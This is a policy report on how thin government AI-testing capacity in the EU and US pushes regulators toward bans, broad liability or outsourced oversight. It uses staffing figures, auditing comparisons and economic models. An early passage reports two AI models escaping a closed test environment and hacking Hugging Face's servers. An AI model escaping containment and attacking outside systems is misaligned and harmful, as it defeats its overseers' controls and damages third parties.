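# How gaps in government technical capacity push AI regulation toward blunt instruments

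## Technical capacity and blunt instruments

Governments regulate most dangerous products by examining them. Engineers at aviation authorities review the design of a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and reviewers at health agencies study a medical device before hospitals may use it. Governments have so far done little of this for artificial intelligence. The firms that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) know far more about how those models behave than any public body does.

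A recurring claim in debates about AI governance is that this gap shapes the rules themselves. Officials who cannot inspect a system cannot enforce a rule that depends on what the system does, so they fall back on cruder measures: banning the product, holding its maker liable for any resulting harm, or letting the firm do the checking and trusting what it reports.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) described this in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its tests and attacking another company's live systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei,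 the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Public authorities depended on what the firm chose to publish because the firm had done the measuring.

### The four parts of technical capacity

Technical capacity is a government body's ability to find out for itself how a system behaves. It consists of skilled staff, money, computing power with the tools to use it, and access to the system. This list adapts the one in *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which used resources, competence and access to compare nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. An audit is an examination of a system or firm against stated criteria by someone other than the people who built it. The paper counts computing power among the resources, but this report lists it separately for AI because a regulator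 can have a budget and good engineers and still own no machines on which to test a large model.

Skilled staff are needed to design tests, run them and judge the results, and the work requires several professions. Stein and colleagues list machine-learning engineers for standard benchmarks, experts on particular dangers such as chemical or biological weapons for adversarial tests (attempts to make a model do what it should not), social scientists for effects on society, and compliance specialists for a firm's internal procedures. Funding pays for these people and determines whether a team lasts beyond a single budget year. Computing power and tools also matter because, even for a routine benchmark, somebody has to format the test data, connect the testing software to the model and pay for the runs.

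Examiners can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an examiner sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the examiner can inspect the model's internal workings, and grey-box access is somewhere between the two. An examiner may also need to see things outside the model, such as the firm's security systems or records of how people use the product. An examiner with only black-box access can show that a model gave a dangerous answer, but would find it much harder to show that no other prompt would produce one.

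A surplus in one part of technical capacity does little to make up for a shortage in another. A regulator with twenty excellent engineers but no access can read little more than what a company publishes. If it has full access but no engineers, nobody on its staff can interpret the files it receives.

A government body may have the legal authority to demand information or impose a rule without the technical capacity to use it. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is close to that position. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The UK has been closer to having capacity without authority. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out in early 2025 that the British institute for AI safety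 already had more than 150 staff but no AI law behind it.

The Hugging Face breach shows why technical capacity and legal authority need separate treatment. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Hiring more engineers in Brussels would not, on its own, have expanded what they had a right to inspect.

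Political will is the readiness of ministers, commissioners and legislators to use the capacity and authority they have, or to pay for more. The same New York Times investigation found that the Commission's leadership had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review instead of mandatory testing. A government can choose a crude rule, or no rule, for reasons unrelated to its supply of engineers, and any test of the claim about capacity has to rule those reasons out first.

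Some properties of AI models are hard for anybody to measure, including the developers. Stein and colleagues note that, when they wrote, there was no common standard for the methods used in adversarial tests, security audits and studies of wider social effects. Where the science is missing, hiring technical staff is useful because it lets a government help develop it, but hiring alone does not give officials a finished test.

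### What makes an instrument blunt

A blunt instrument is a rule that treats safe and dangerous cases alike because it is based on something easy to observe rather than on the risk itself. That might be the supplier's country, the size of a model or the sector that uses it. As a result, the rule blocks some harmless cases and allows some harmful ones.

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. A total ban stops all ten, along with the 90 safe ones. With no rule, all 100 are released, including the ten dangerous ones. A regulator who can observe only size might ban the 30 largest models, which would stop seven dangerous models and 23 safe ones but let three dangerous ones through. A regulator with a decent test for danger might stop nine dangerous models and four safe ones.

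Comparing these rules requires weighting each kind of error. Let S be the number of safe models stopped, D the number of dangerous models let through, and k how many times worse it is to let a dangerous model through than to stop a safe one. The loss from a rule is then L = S + kD.

| Rule | Safe models stopped (S) | Dangerous models let through (D) | Loss if k = 20 | Loss if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
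| No rule | 0 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Forbid the 30 largest | 23 | 3 | 83 | 323 |
| Forbid all | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Test each model | 4 | 1 | 24 | 104 |

Without a test, the regulator in this example can forbid more or forbid less, but either change reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Technical capacity gives the regulator a test that reduces both. But if a dangerous release is a hundred times worse than a needless stop, the total ban is better than even a good test, because the test still misses one dangerous model in ten. "Blunt" therefore describes how a rule sorts cases, and a blunt rule may still be the right choice.

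A ban is not always blunt, either. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act forbids AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. Hardly any such systems are safe, so a ban separates harmful systems from harmless ones about as well as an inspection would. A ban is blunt when it covers many harmless systems and nobody in government can tell which they are.

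### The instruments compared

A ban is a rule or order that forbids a product, supplier or use outright, either temporarily or permanently. Its enforcers need only recognise what is forbidden. Most of its errors come from blocking safe cases, but it also misses any danger outside the forbidden category. For example, a ban on one supplier does nothing about an identical flaw in another supplier's product.

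Broad liability is a duty to pay for harm that legislators define by the outcome or by an open standard such as "reasonable care", without setting a technical rule in advance. It does not directly prevent any release. Courts assess the technical questions only after someone has been harmed, using expert witnesses whom the parties pay. A careful developer who cannot predict what a judge will count as careful may still hold back a harmless product. A careless one may still release a dangerous product and never pay, if the victims cannot trace the harm to its source or the firm has too little money to cover it. Voss, speaking on a podcast after the summer's hacking incidents, complained that enforcement of the AI Act was weak and that the Commission had neglected AI liability, so at least one prominent legislator wants both regulation and liability.

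The more precise alternatives all require someone in government, or someone whose work the government can check, to measure the risk. A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve in a stated test and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. A familiar example is car safety in the United States, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares with AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls. Its researchers analyse and publish the data, and prescribe national standards based on it. A carmaker that finds a cheaper way to protect passengers may use it.

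Licensing after testing goes further, because the maker may not sell the product until an examiner approves it. Aircraft and many medical devices reach the market this way. Under targeted inspection, firms may sell without prior approval, and inspectors examine firms they have reason to suspect, or pick some at random so that every firm knows it could be inspected. Inspectors' access to information varies across the regimes that Stein and colleagues studied. Auditors of nuclear plant cybersecurity get information on demand, while auditors of power grid cybersecurity get it only when they suspect a problem.

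Performance standards and licensing need good testing to be precise. A standard built on a poor test can be as blunt as a ban, since developers will pass the test whether or not their models are safe. Licensing becomes a formality if the examiner reads the application but doesn't test the model.

In outsourced oversight, the regulated firm, or an auditor it pays, does the measuring that the regulator relies on. This counts as a blunt instrument, alongside bans and liability, whenever the state cannot check what it receives, even though it forbids nothing, costs the firm little and often comes with detailed technical paperwork. Suppose two developers each report that they tested a model for dangerous capabilities and found none, but one tested hard for two months and the other ran only a few prompts. An official who can repeat a sample of the tests will notice the difference. An official who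 cannot must accept both reports or reject both, and in practice accepts them. Compliance then depends on whether a report exists, which is easy to observe, so safe and dangerous models both pass. Unlike a ban, which errs mainly by stopping too much, outsourced oversight errs mainly by letting too much through, and this error stays invisible until something goes wrong.

The people who do the measuring also have reasons to be lenient. Stein and colleagues observe from research on auditing that auditors the firm selects and pays hope for repeat business, and that internal auditors share the firm's pressure to cut costs and release on time. They add that private parties with inside access do not always pass on what they learn, citing oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors of the American energy company Enron, who withheld information as part of its accounting scandal. A regulator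 that leaves the measuring to others for years therefore also loses the chance to learn how to do it.

Private auditing can work in some fields. For radio-frequency devices in the United States, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. This works because the possible harm is fairly low, the tests are standardised and there are far too many devices for officials to test one by one. Frontier models differ on all three points. Some of the possible harms are severe, the tests are unsettled and only a few firms build the models. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

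### The gap in late 2026: the European Union

When the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported a slightly higher count from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times also put the unit at about 40. The difference matters little and is probably due to when each count was made and who was included.

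Larger staff totals are easier to misread as technical capacity. The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff in six units, but that total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, and one of the units promotes excellence in AI and robotics. These people do necessary work, but few of them could test a model. The unit that could do so has roughly a quarter of the office's staff.

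Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of officials from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech account of the letter. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in the summer of 2025 that Voss had asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units combined. It put the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of what its British counterpart started with. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people to help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out systems under supervision. It is unclear how many of the 53 would test frontier models.

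AI Founders concluded that with 36 officials, enforcement will be selective and will follow complaints, so a firm's main risk for now is being reported rather than randomly audited. The Commission has opened one complaints tool for the public, another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Complaints are a reasonable source of information about harms that people can see, such as an unlabelled deepfake, but a poor one about a model's dangerous capabilities, because there is no victim to complain until somebody uses them. Whistleblowers can provide some of this information, but only if the firm's own employees have looked for the capability and found it.

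Capacity is even weaker at the national level than at the Commission. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, but most member states have been late with even the easiest step in building an office, which is naming it. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

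### The gap in late 2026: the United States

The American counterpart is a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. According to ABC News, that is about an eighth of the British counterpart's annual budget.

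In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the job required. He also offered and withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later.

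Stein and colleagues give market salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer in 2024. At those rates, $10 million would pay for 55 to 67 engineers, $20 million for 110 to 133, and $100 million for about 550 to 670. These estimates are generous because they assume the centre would spend nothing on computing, offices, benefits or other staff. Government salaries are often lower than market ones, so the same money could pay for more engineers, but the posts would be harder to fill.

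CAISI's problems go beyond money. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Its staff may well be testing as much as before, but state legislators, foreign regulators and independent researchers can no longer use or check the results, so any change in headcount would understate the loss to public knowledge.

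In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political staff will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre could gain resources and lose independence at the same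 time. It still has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, so the United States has some technical capacity, but that capacity is small, its place in government is unsettled, and it comes with no power to compel developers to submit models.

### Comparison with nuclear, aviation and medical-device auditing

There is no settled figure for how many people would be enough. Stein and colleagues approached the question by counting the auditors whom American regulators employ in other industries. They counted only staff who do auditing in a broad sense, such as inspection, surveillance and evaluation. To adjust for industry size, they divided the number of audit staff by the industry's yearly revenue in billions of dollars, then multiplied by 25, because the US generative AI industry had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024.

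In aviation, the calculation starts with 1,822 audit staff at the Federal Aviation Administration and $63 billion in commercial aircraft revenue, or 28.9 auditors per billion dollars. Multiplying that ratio by 25 gives 723 people, which Stein and colleagues report as a range of 600 to 900.

| US auditing regime | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff scaled to a $25 billion AI industry | Technical specialists among staff |
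|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, cybersecurity only | 40 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 28.92 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power grid, cybersecurity only | under 30 | 13.58 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 6.54 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.19 | under 30 | 0–20% |

Stein and colleagues concluded from this that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU would need hundreds of auditors if AI remains risky and concentrated in a few firms. They call the calculation "a first, simplistic estimate".

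The nuclear row is the least reliable and is best left out of any argument about AI staffing. It covers only computer security audits at nuclear plants and leaves out reactor safety, which is what most readers will think of. Its revenue figure is an estimate of what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity products, derived from a global market figure through a chain of assumed shares, whereas the aviation row uses the aviation industry's own sales. This small denominator makes the ratio very large. The ratio is also miscalculated. Stein and colleagues count 36 auditors and $0.36 billion of revenue, which gives 100 auditors per billion dollars, not 66.67, and would put the scaled figure at 2,500, above the top of their own range.

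The aviation and medical-device rows are more reliable, but their staff counts also include guesses. The aviation agency's Flight Standards division had 5,140 people and three areas of responsibility, so the researchers assigned a third of the staff to the area that includes inspection, then subtracted a fifth for enforcement work. For medical devices, they estimated the size of an office from its share of the senior managers. These counts could easily be a third too high or too low.

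The assumption that audit work grows in step with revenue is more doubtful than any single figure. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the demand for audits does not necessarily track the size of the industry. If a developer doubles its sales of one model, the number of models to test stays the same. But a model that spreads into hospitals, banks and power stations can do more kinds of damage, which require more kinds of tests. The comparison also does not establish that the older regimes have the right number of auditors, because Stein and colleagues described what regulators have but did not measure whether it works.

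Even so, the figures help put the European numbers in context. A unit of 36 is about a third of the low end of the medical-device range and a seventeenth of the low end of the aviation range. The 160 people the open letter asks for by 2030 would put the EU inside the medical-device range. The request is less ambitious than it sounds in Brussels, because that range is the lower of the two usable comparisons and is based on the American industry's revenue in 2024, six years before the deadline.

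Stein and colleagues also estimated staffing needs by asking 11 practitioners from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profit organisations how many people it takes to audit one model. A standard automated benchmark needs one to three people for a week. Four kinds of work are more demanding: adversarial testing by experts, attempts to draw out hidden capabilities and tendencies, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its effects on society. The practitioners expected that within one to three years, if the risks proved high, each of these would need 10 to 100 people for a month. Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model.

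Stein and colleagues assume there are six leading developers. If each released one major model a year, the four kinds of test would occupy between 20 and 200 people full time. The AI Office's 36 people would be enough for the lowest estimate but far too few for the highest. If each developer released two major models a year, the tests would require between 40 and 400 people, more than the unit has even on the lowest estimate. These figures exclude time spent inventing new tests, checking the firms' own reports or following a model after its release.

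## The argument from missing capacity to cruder rules

Brussels and Washington are short of people who can test AI models. Several more steps separate that shortage from the claim that governments without technical capacity end up with cruder rules. Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. A precise rule depends on how dangerous each system is, so somebody has to measure the danger.
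2. Measuring the danger takes technical capacity.
3. The regulator lacks that capacity.
4. The regulator has to act anyway.
5. The only rules left are those that officials can check cheaply or that somebody else checks for them.

If all five premises are true, the regulator will choose a ban, broad liability or outsourced oversight. Each premise is open to objection, and the last two are the weakest.

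### Measurement and who can do it

Officials can sometimes regulate a danger without measuring it directly. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note that a regulator can project a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without installing detectors. A rule about inputs can then be precise and easy to check. If some easily observed feature of an AI system predicted its danger equally well, premise 1 would fail.

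General-purpose models are unlikely to have such a feature, because much of the danger depends on how people use them. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and then lets it answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. The model's size and design are the same in both jobs, so an official who knew only those facts could not tell the harmless use from the dangerous one. The objection is stronger for tools with a single job, such as classifying tumours. Coglianese and Crum think regulators can often describe in detail what a well-designed tool of this kind looks like.

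Premise 2 is true, but the capacity need not belong to the government. According to Coglianese and Crum, users have found notable biases and flaws in language models that the developers had missed. The proposal for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) also relies on expertise outside the state. Outside expertise reduces the capacity a government needs, but somebody in government still has to decide whom to believe. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a government relying on outside audits must trust both the auditors' independence and the accuracy of their work, and that neither is easy to secure. Engin, Gordon and colleagues add in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that a regulator can order a firm to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether its system is transparent.

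Whether the regulator lacks capacity (premise 3) depends on the country and the year. Guha and colleagues, writing soon after the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, found that no American agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI. Several governments have since built testing bodies, so the premise is now a matter of degree.

A more serious objection is that the shortage may extend beyond government. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe evaluation as thin in both the private and public sectors, which rely heavily on static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests that reveal little about real-world performance. Guha and colleagues distinguish technical feasibility (a workable method exists) from institutional feasibility (the executive branch could carry it out). Their example is a rule requiring developers to watermark AI-generated text. If nobody can watermark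 text reliably, even a well-staffed agency might fall back on a crude rule.

### Why a ban can beat a finer rule

A formal argument supports Premise 5. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why governments so often limit or forbid activities that most economists would rather tax. They answered that breaches of a limit are often cheaper to discover.

They illustrate this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. A government could instead put an extra tax on Sunday sales, so people who really want a drink could pay extra for one. But shopkeepers could record Sunday sales as Saturday ones, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch them. Under a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any passer-by can complain.

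The model has two types of firm, which pollute equally. Each firm's pollution costs society an amount t. Valuable firms gain B from operating and marginal firms gain b, with B greater than t and t greater than b. Society therefore does best if the valuable firms stay open and the marginal ones close. Let v be the share of valuable firms. If every firm operates, average welfare per firm is

W₀ = vB + (1 − v)b − t.

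Glaeser and Shleifer assume that W₀ is negative, so closing the whole industry, which gives zero, is better than leaving it alone.

Next they add an enforcer, who might be an official or an angry neighbour. The enforcer gains A from each conviction and pays c to prove a breach in court. Finding a breach of the ban costs nothing, but finding an unpaid tax costs K. The enforcer does not care which firms are valuable.

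Under a ban, enforcers go to court only if A is greater than c. If A is greater than c and the fine is high enough, every firm closes and welfare is zero. If A is not greater than c, firms ignore the ban and welfare is W₀.

Under a tax equal to t, enforcers investigate only if A is greater than K + c. Below that level, nobody investigates or pays and every firm keeps polluting, so welfare is again W₀. Above it, enforcers investigate just often enough to make the expected fine equal to the tax. If the fine is Z, they catch a share t/Z of the firms that don't pay. A marginal firm then loses money whether it pays or cheats, so it closes. The valuable firms stay open, and average welfare is v(B − t), which is positive. Some valuable firms still cheat. An investigation costs K and brings in A − c if the firm cheated, so the share of cheats settles at K/(A − c).

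Suppose, for illustration, that B = 10, b = 1, t = 6 and v = 0.4. With no enforcement, average welfare is 4 + 0.6 − 6 = −1.4. With a working tax, it is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Let c = 1 and K = 4.

| Enforcer's gain from a conviction (A) | Welfare under the tax | Welfare under the ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | Tax |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0 | Ban |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 | Neither works |

In the middle row, the ban works better in practice, even though the tax is better in theory. In the bottom row, the enforcer is too weak to uphold even a ban, so the only feasible policy is to leave the industry alone.

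The finer rule in the model is a tax, but the same reasoning applies to any rule whose breaches are hard to see, including a duty to keep an AI model's dangerous capabilities below some level. Technical capacity lowers K, because engineers with access to the AI model can find a breach at a lower cost than an official reading the developer's summary. As K falls towards zero, the range in which the ban is the better rule disappears.

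The model also helps explain why complaint-driven enforcement, which AI Founders expects in the EU, works better for bans than for testing duties. A competitor can see that a rival is selling a banned product, but not whether the rival ran its safety tests properly.

Instead of settling for a ban, governments could reward enforcers better or subsidise their searches. Glaeser and Shleifer object that this tempts enforcers to bring illegitimate cases and leads to more false convictions. That worry is fair for bounties but weaker for engineers, because their tests can show that a firm is innocent as well as guilty.

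Three assumptions limit what we can conclude about AI from the model. It assumes that a regulator can detect breaches of a ban at no cost, which is roughly true for an app in an app store but much less true for an AI model that people download and run on their own machines. It also assumes a benevolent government, so it explains when a ban would be sensible, but only indirectly when a real government will impose one. Most importantly, it assumes that an unregulated industry does more harm than good. If W₀ were positive, a regulator who could not enforce the tax would do better to have no rule.

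### A worked example

This illustrative example replaces the tax with an audit and lets the amount of danger vary. As in the earlier example, ten of 100 systems are dangerous. Each safe system that people can use is worth +2 to society, each dangerous one that people can use is worth −30, and each blocked system is worth 0.

With no rule, the 90 safe systems add 180 and the ten dangerous ones subtract 300, so the total is −120. With a ban, the total is zero. A good audit costs 0.3 per system, catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. It lets through 81 safe systems worth 162 and one dangerous system worth −30. Subtracting 30 for the audits leaves a total of +102.

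A regulator with little capacity might pay the same amount for a much worse audit that catches half of the dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 30% of the safe ones. That audit lets through 63 safe systems, together worth 126, and five dangerous ones, together worth −150. The net value after costs is −54, so the ban is the better choice.

If only five of the 100 systems are dangerous, the ranking changes.

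| Policy | Total with 10 dangerous systems | Total with 5 dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −120 | +40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Good audit | +102 | +126 |
| Weak audit | −54 | +28 |

The weak audit is now better than a ban, but doing nothing is better than either. The audit stops only half the danger, and the loss of the safe systems it blocks, plus the cost of running it, outweighs that benefit.

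By the same arithmetic, the good audit is the best policy whenever the dangerous share of systems lies between about 2% and 31%. The weak audit is best only between about 5.8% and 6.7%, a range so narrow that a regulator would hardly ever be in it. Missing capacity therefore leaves a regulator to choose between a ban and inaction, and the choice depends on how many systems it believes are dangerous. Two governments with equally poor laboratories could adopt opposite policies because one thinks 5% of systems are dangerous and the other thinks 10% are.

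Neither government is in a good position to know which figure is right, since estimating the share of dangerous systems also requires testing them, so both have to rely on other sources. Guha and colleagues describe how an unpublished study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spread through the press in 2023. It reported that students without scientific training had spent an hour with chatbots and obtained pointers on causing a pandemic. Such reports fed proposals to halt the development of large language models, to ban or restrict open ones above a certain capacity, and to require registration or licences. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia and argued that nobody had established how much risk the models of that time added. People tend to demand strict regulation of dangers they dread, and an official with no measurements has little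 evidence to counter that dread or to check a developer's assurance that its systems are safe.

### Rules, standards and the choice to decide later

The argument so far applies when a regulator has to settle technical questions before anyone is harmed. Under an open standard such as "reasonable care", courts settle those questions later.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice by comparing when the costs of working out what the law requires arise. With a rule, legislators or regulators bear those costs in advance. A standard costs them little to write, but each firm then has to guess what it requires, and each court has to settle the matter afterwards. A rule is therefore worth its initial cost when many similar cases will arise, while a standard is cheaper when cases are rare or vary widely.

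Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs nothing to write and 3 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 50 cases. If officials lack expertise and have to spend 200 to write a rule of the same quality, it is cheaper only after 100 cases. If the technology changes so quickly that the rule is obsolete after 40 cases, the standard is cheaper whether the rule cost 100 or 200 to write. Missing capacity and rapid change both push legislators towards standards, which is how premise 5 leads to broad liability.

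The objection is that courts may know even less about AI than regulators do. Kaplow's comparison favours a standard only if the later decision-maker can learn the answer without too much difficulty. Coglianese and Crum doubt that this will be easy with AI, since plaintiffs may struggle to show which company caused a harm or that it was foreseeable. Steven Shavell's work comparing liability with regulation gives further reasons why liability can fail to make firms careful.

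Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A total ban is a simple rule, for example, while a tax code is a complex one. This distinction helps clarify that officials who lack expertise have two options, which the word "blunt" can obscure. They can write a law so simple that applying it takes no expertise, such as a ban. Or they can write an open-ended law, such as a duty of reasonable care, and let somebody else supply the expertise later.

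### Regulating how firms manage risk

Coglianese and Lazer offer the best reason to doubt that only blunt rules remain. They distinguish three stages at which a government can intervene. It can tell a firm which equipment or methods to use, set results for the firm to achieve, or require the firm to plan how to control its own risks. They call the last management-based regulation.

In their framework, the choice of regulation depends on two features of an industry. If the government can measure results cheaply, a performance standard will work. If firms are similar to each other and stable over time, the government can find one good method and require everybody to use it. Management-based regulation is most justified where results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly, which is a fair description of AI.

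American meat inspectors, for example, used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does little to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify every stage where contamination could occur, set a limit for each critical stage, monitor it, keep records and correct any breach. Plants choose their own limits and methods. Inspectors may review the plan and records, take samples and make their own measurements.

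This form of regulation is precise because each plant gets controls suited to its own hazards, and the government did not need to know in advance what those controls should be. Coglianese and Crum recommend the same approach for general-purpose AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) rejects fixed regulatory barriers as unrealistic for the technology, and their *Regulating Multifunctionality* argues that management-based rules remove the need for regulators to know every AI tool in detail. If they are right, a regulator can do without much of the capacity that premises 1 and 2 seem to require.

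The value of requiring firms to plan depends largely on whether they carry out their plans. A Massachusetts law makes large users of toxic chemicals draw up plans to reduce their use, and a state-authorised planner must certify each one. But firms do not have to follow their plans, and the public cannot read them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the benefits of this approach will remain only potential unless the regulator can make firms take public goals seriously when they plan and then act on the plans. They also acknowledge that it is often unclear what counts as good management. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for such strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

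A food inspector who doubts a plant's records can swab a surface and send the sample to a laboratory. An AI regulator needs a comparable way to check a developer's claims. Without one, officials can confirm that a developer has a risk plan but not that the plan controls any risk, and management-based regulation leaves oversight to the developers themselves. Coglianese and Crum themselves say that regulators of general-purpose AI will need more money, better tools and top talent, and that firms' efforts may slacken if nobody in government is paying attention. Their approach reduces the capacity a government needs to write the rule much more than the capacity it needs to enforce it.

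### Inaction, vague laws and elaborate laws

Premise 4 holds that the regulator has to act, but often it does not. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them, or about one in eight. Bills fail for many reasons, so the figure cannot show that missing capacity stopped the others, but it does show that pressure to legislate does not always lead to a law.

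The political scientists Huber and McCarty offer a theory in which weak administration itself causes inaction. Their model, in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, has a legislature that proposes a law, a president who may veto it and an official who carries it out. The law sets a permitted range of policies. The official aims for a particular policy, but the outcome misses it by a random error of up to Ω in either direction, where a larger Ω means a less capable bureaucracy. Politicians see the outcome but not the official's target, and the official risks a penalty if the outcome falls outside the permitted range.

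Low capacity does damage in two ways. Huber and McCarty call the simpler one the efficiency effect. Errors make a new programme less valuable to everybody, and in their model the expected loss from errors is Ω²/6, so doubling the largest possible error quadruples the loss. The other is the compliance effect. In an agency that makes large mistakes, an official who tries hard to obey the law will often miss anyway, and one who drifts towards a policy they personally prefer adds little to the risk of a penalty, so the threat of punishment has less influence. When penalties are small, doubling the largest possible error halves the distance any law can move the official from their own preference.

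Legislators who foresee this can leave things as they are or pass a law that gives the official more leeway. Huber and McCarty therefore predict more gridlock and looser statutes where capacity is low, but not more bans. In that respect, their theory counts against the argument that missing capacity leads to cruder rules.

For historical evidence, Huber and McCarty look at how many changes each two-year Congress made to the United States Code. The average was 240 in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883 and around 340 in the decade after. By 1920, merit rules covered 80% of the federal workforce, and the average had risen above 1,300. They caution that these patterns are not hard evidence of cause and effect, and a growing industrial economy would have needed more laws in any case.

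Huber and McCarty's model can be reconciled with Glaeser and Shleifer's. Huber and McCarty apply the same error to every policy the official might carry out, while Glaeser and Shleifer let the difficulty of enforcement vary with the type of rule. Legislators have a reason to prefer a ban if a weak agency can manage it but would bungle a testing regime, and a reason to do nothing if the agency would bungle both, as in the bottom row of the tax example. The two pairs of authors also define capacity differently. Huber and McCarty include control over subordinates and freedom from corruption, and a government may have plenty of both without employing anyone who understands neural networks.

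A jurisdiction's size also matters. Mulligan and Shleifer, in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, argue that every new area of regulation has a fixed cost, since somebody has to draft the rules and often has to set up and staff an office. A large population spreads that cost over more people. They measured the volume of law in 37 American states and found that a 1% larger population was associated with about 0.31% more law, so a state with twice as many people had roughly 24% more. Larger states also adopted particular laws earlier. By this logic, small jurisdictions without AI expertise will mostly wait and then copy a larger neighbour. These results bear on premise 4 but not premise 5, because the volume of a state's law doesn't measure how blunt it is.

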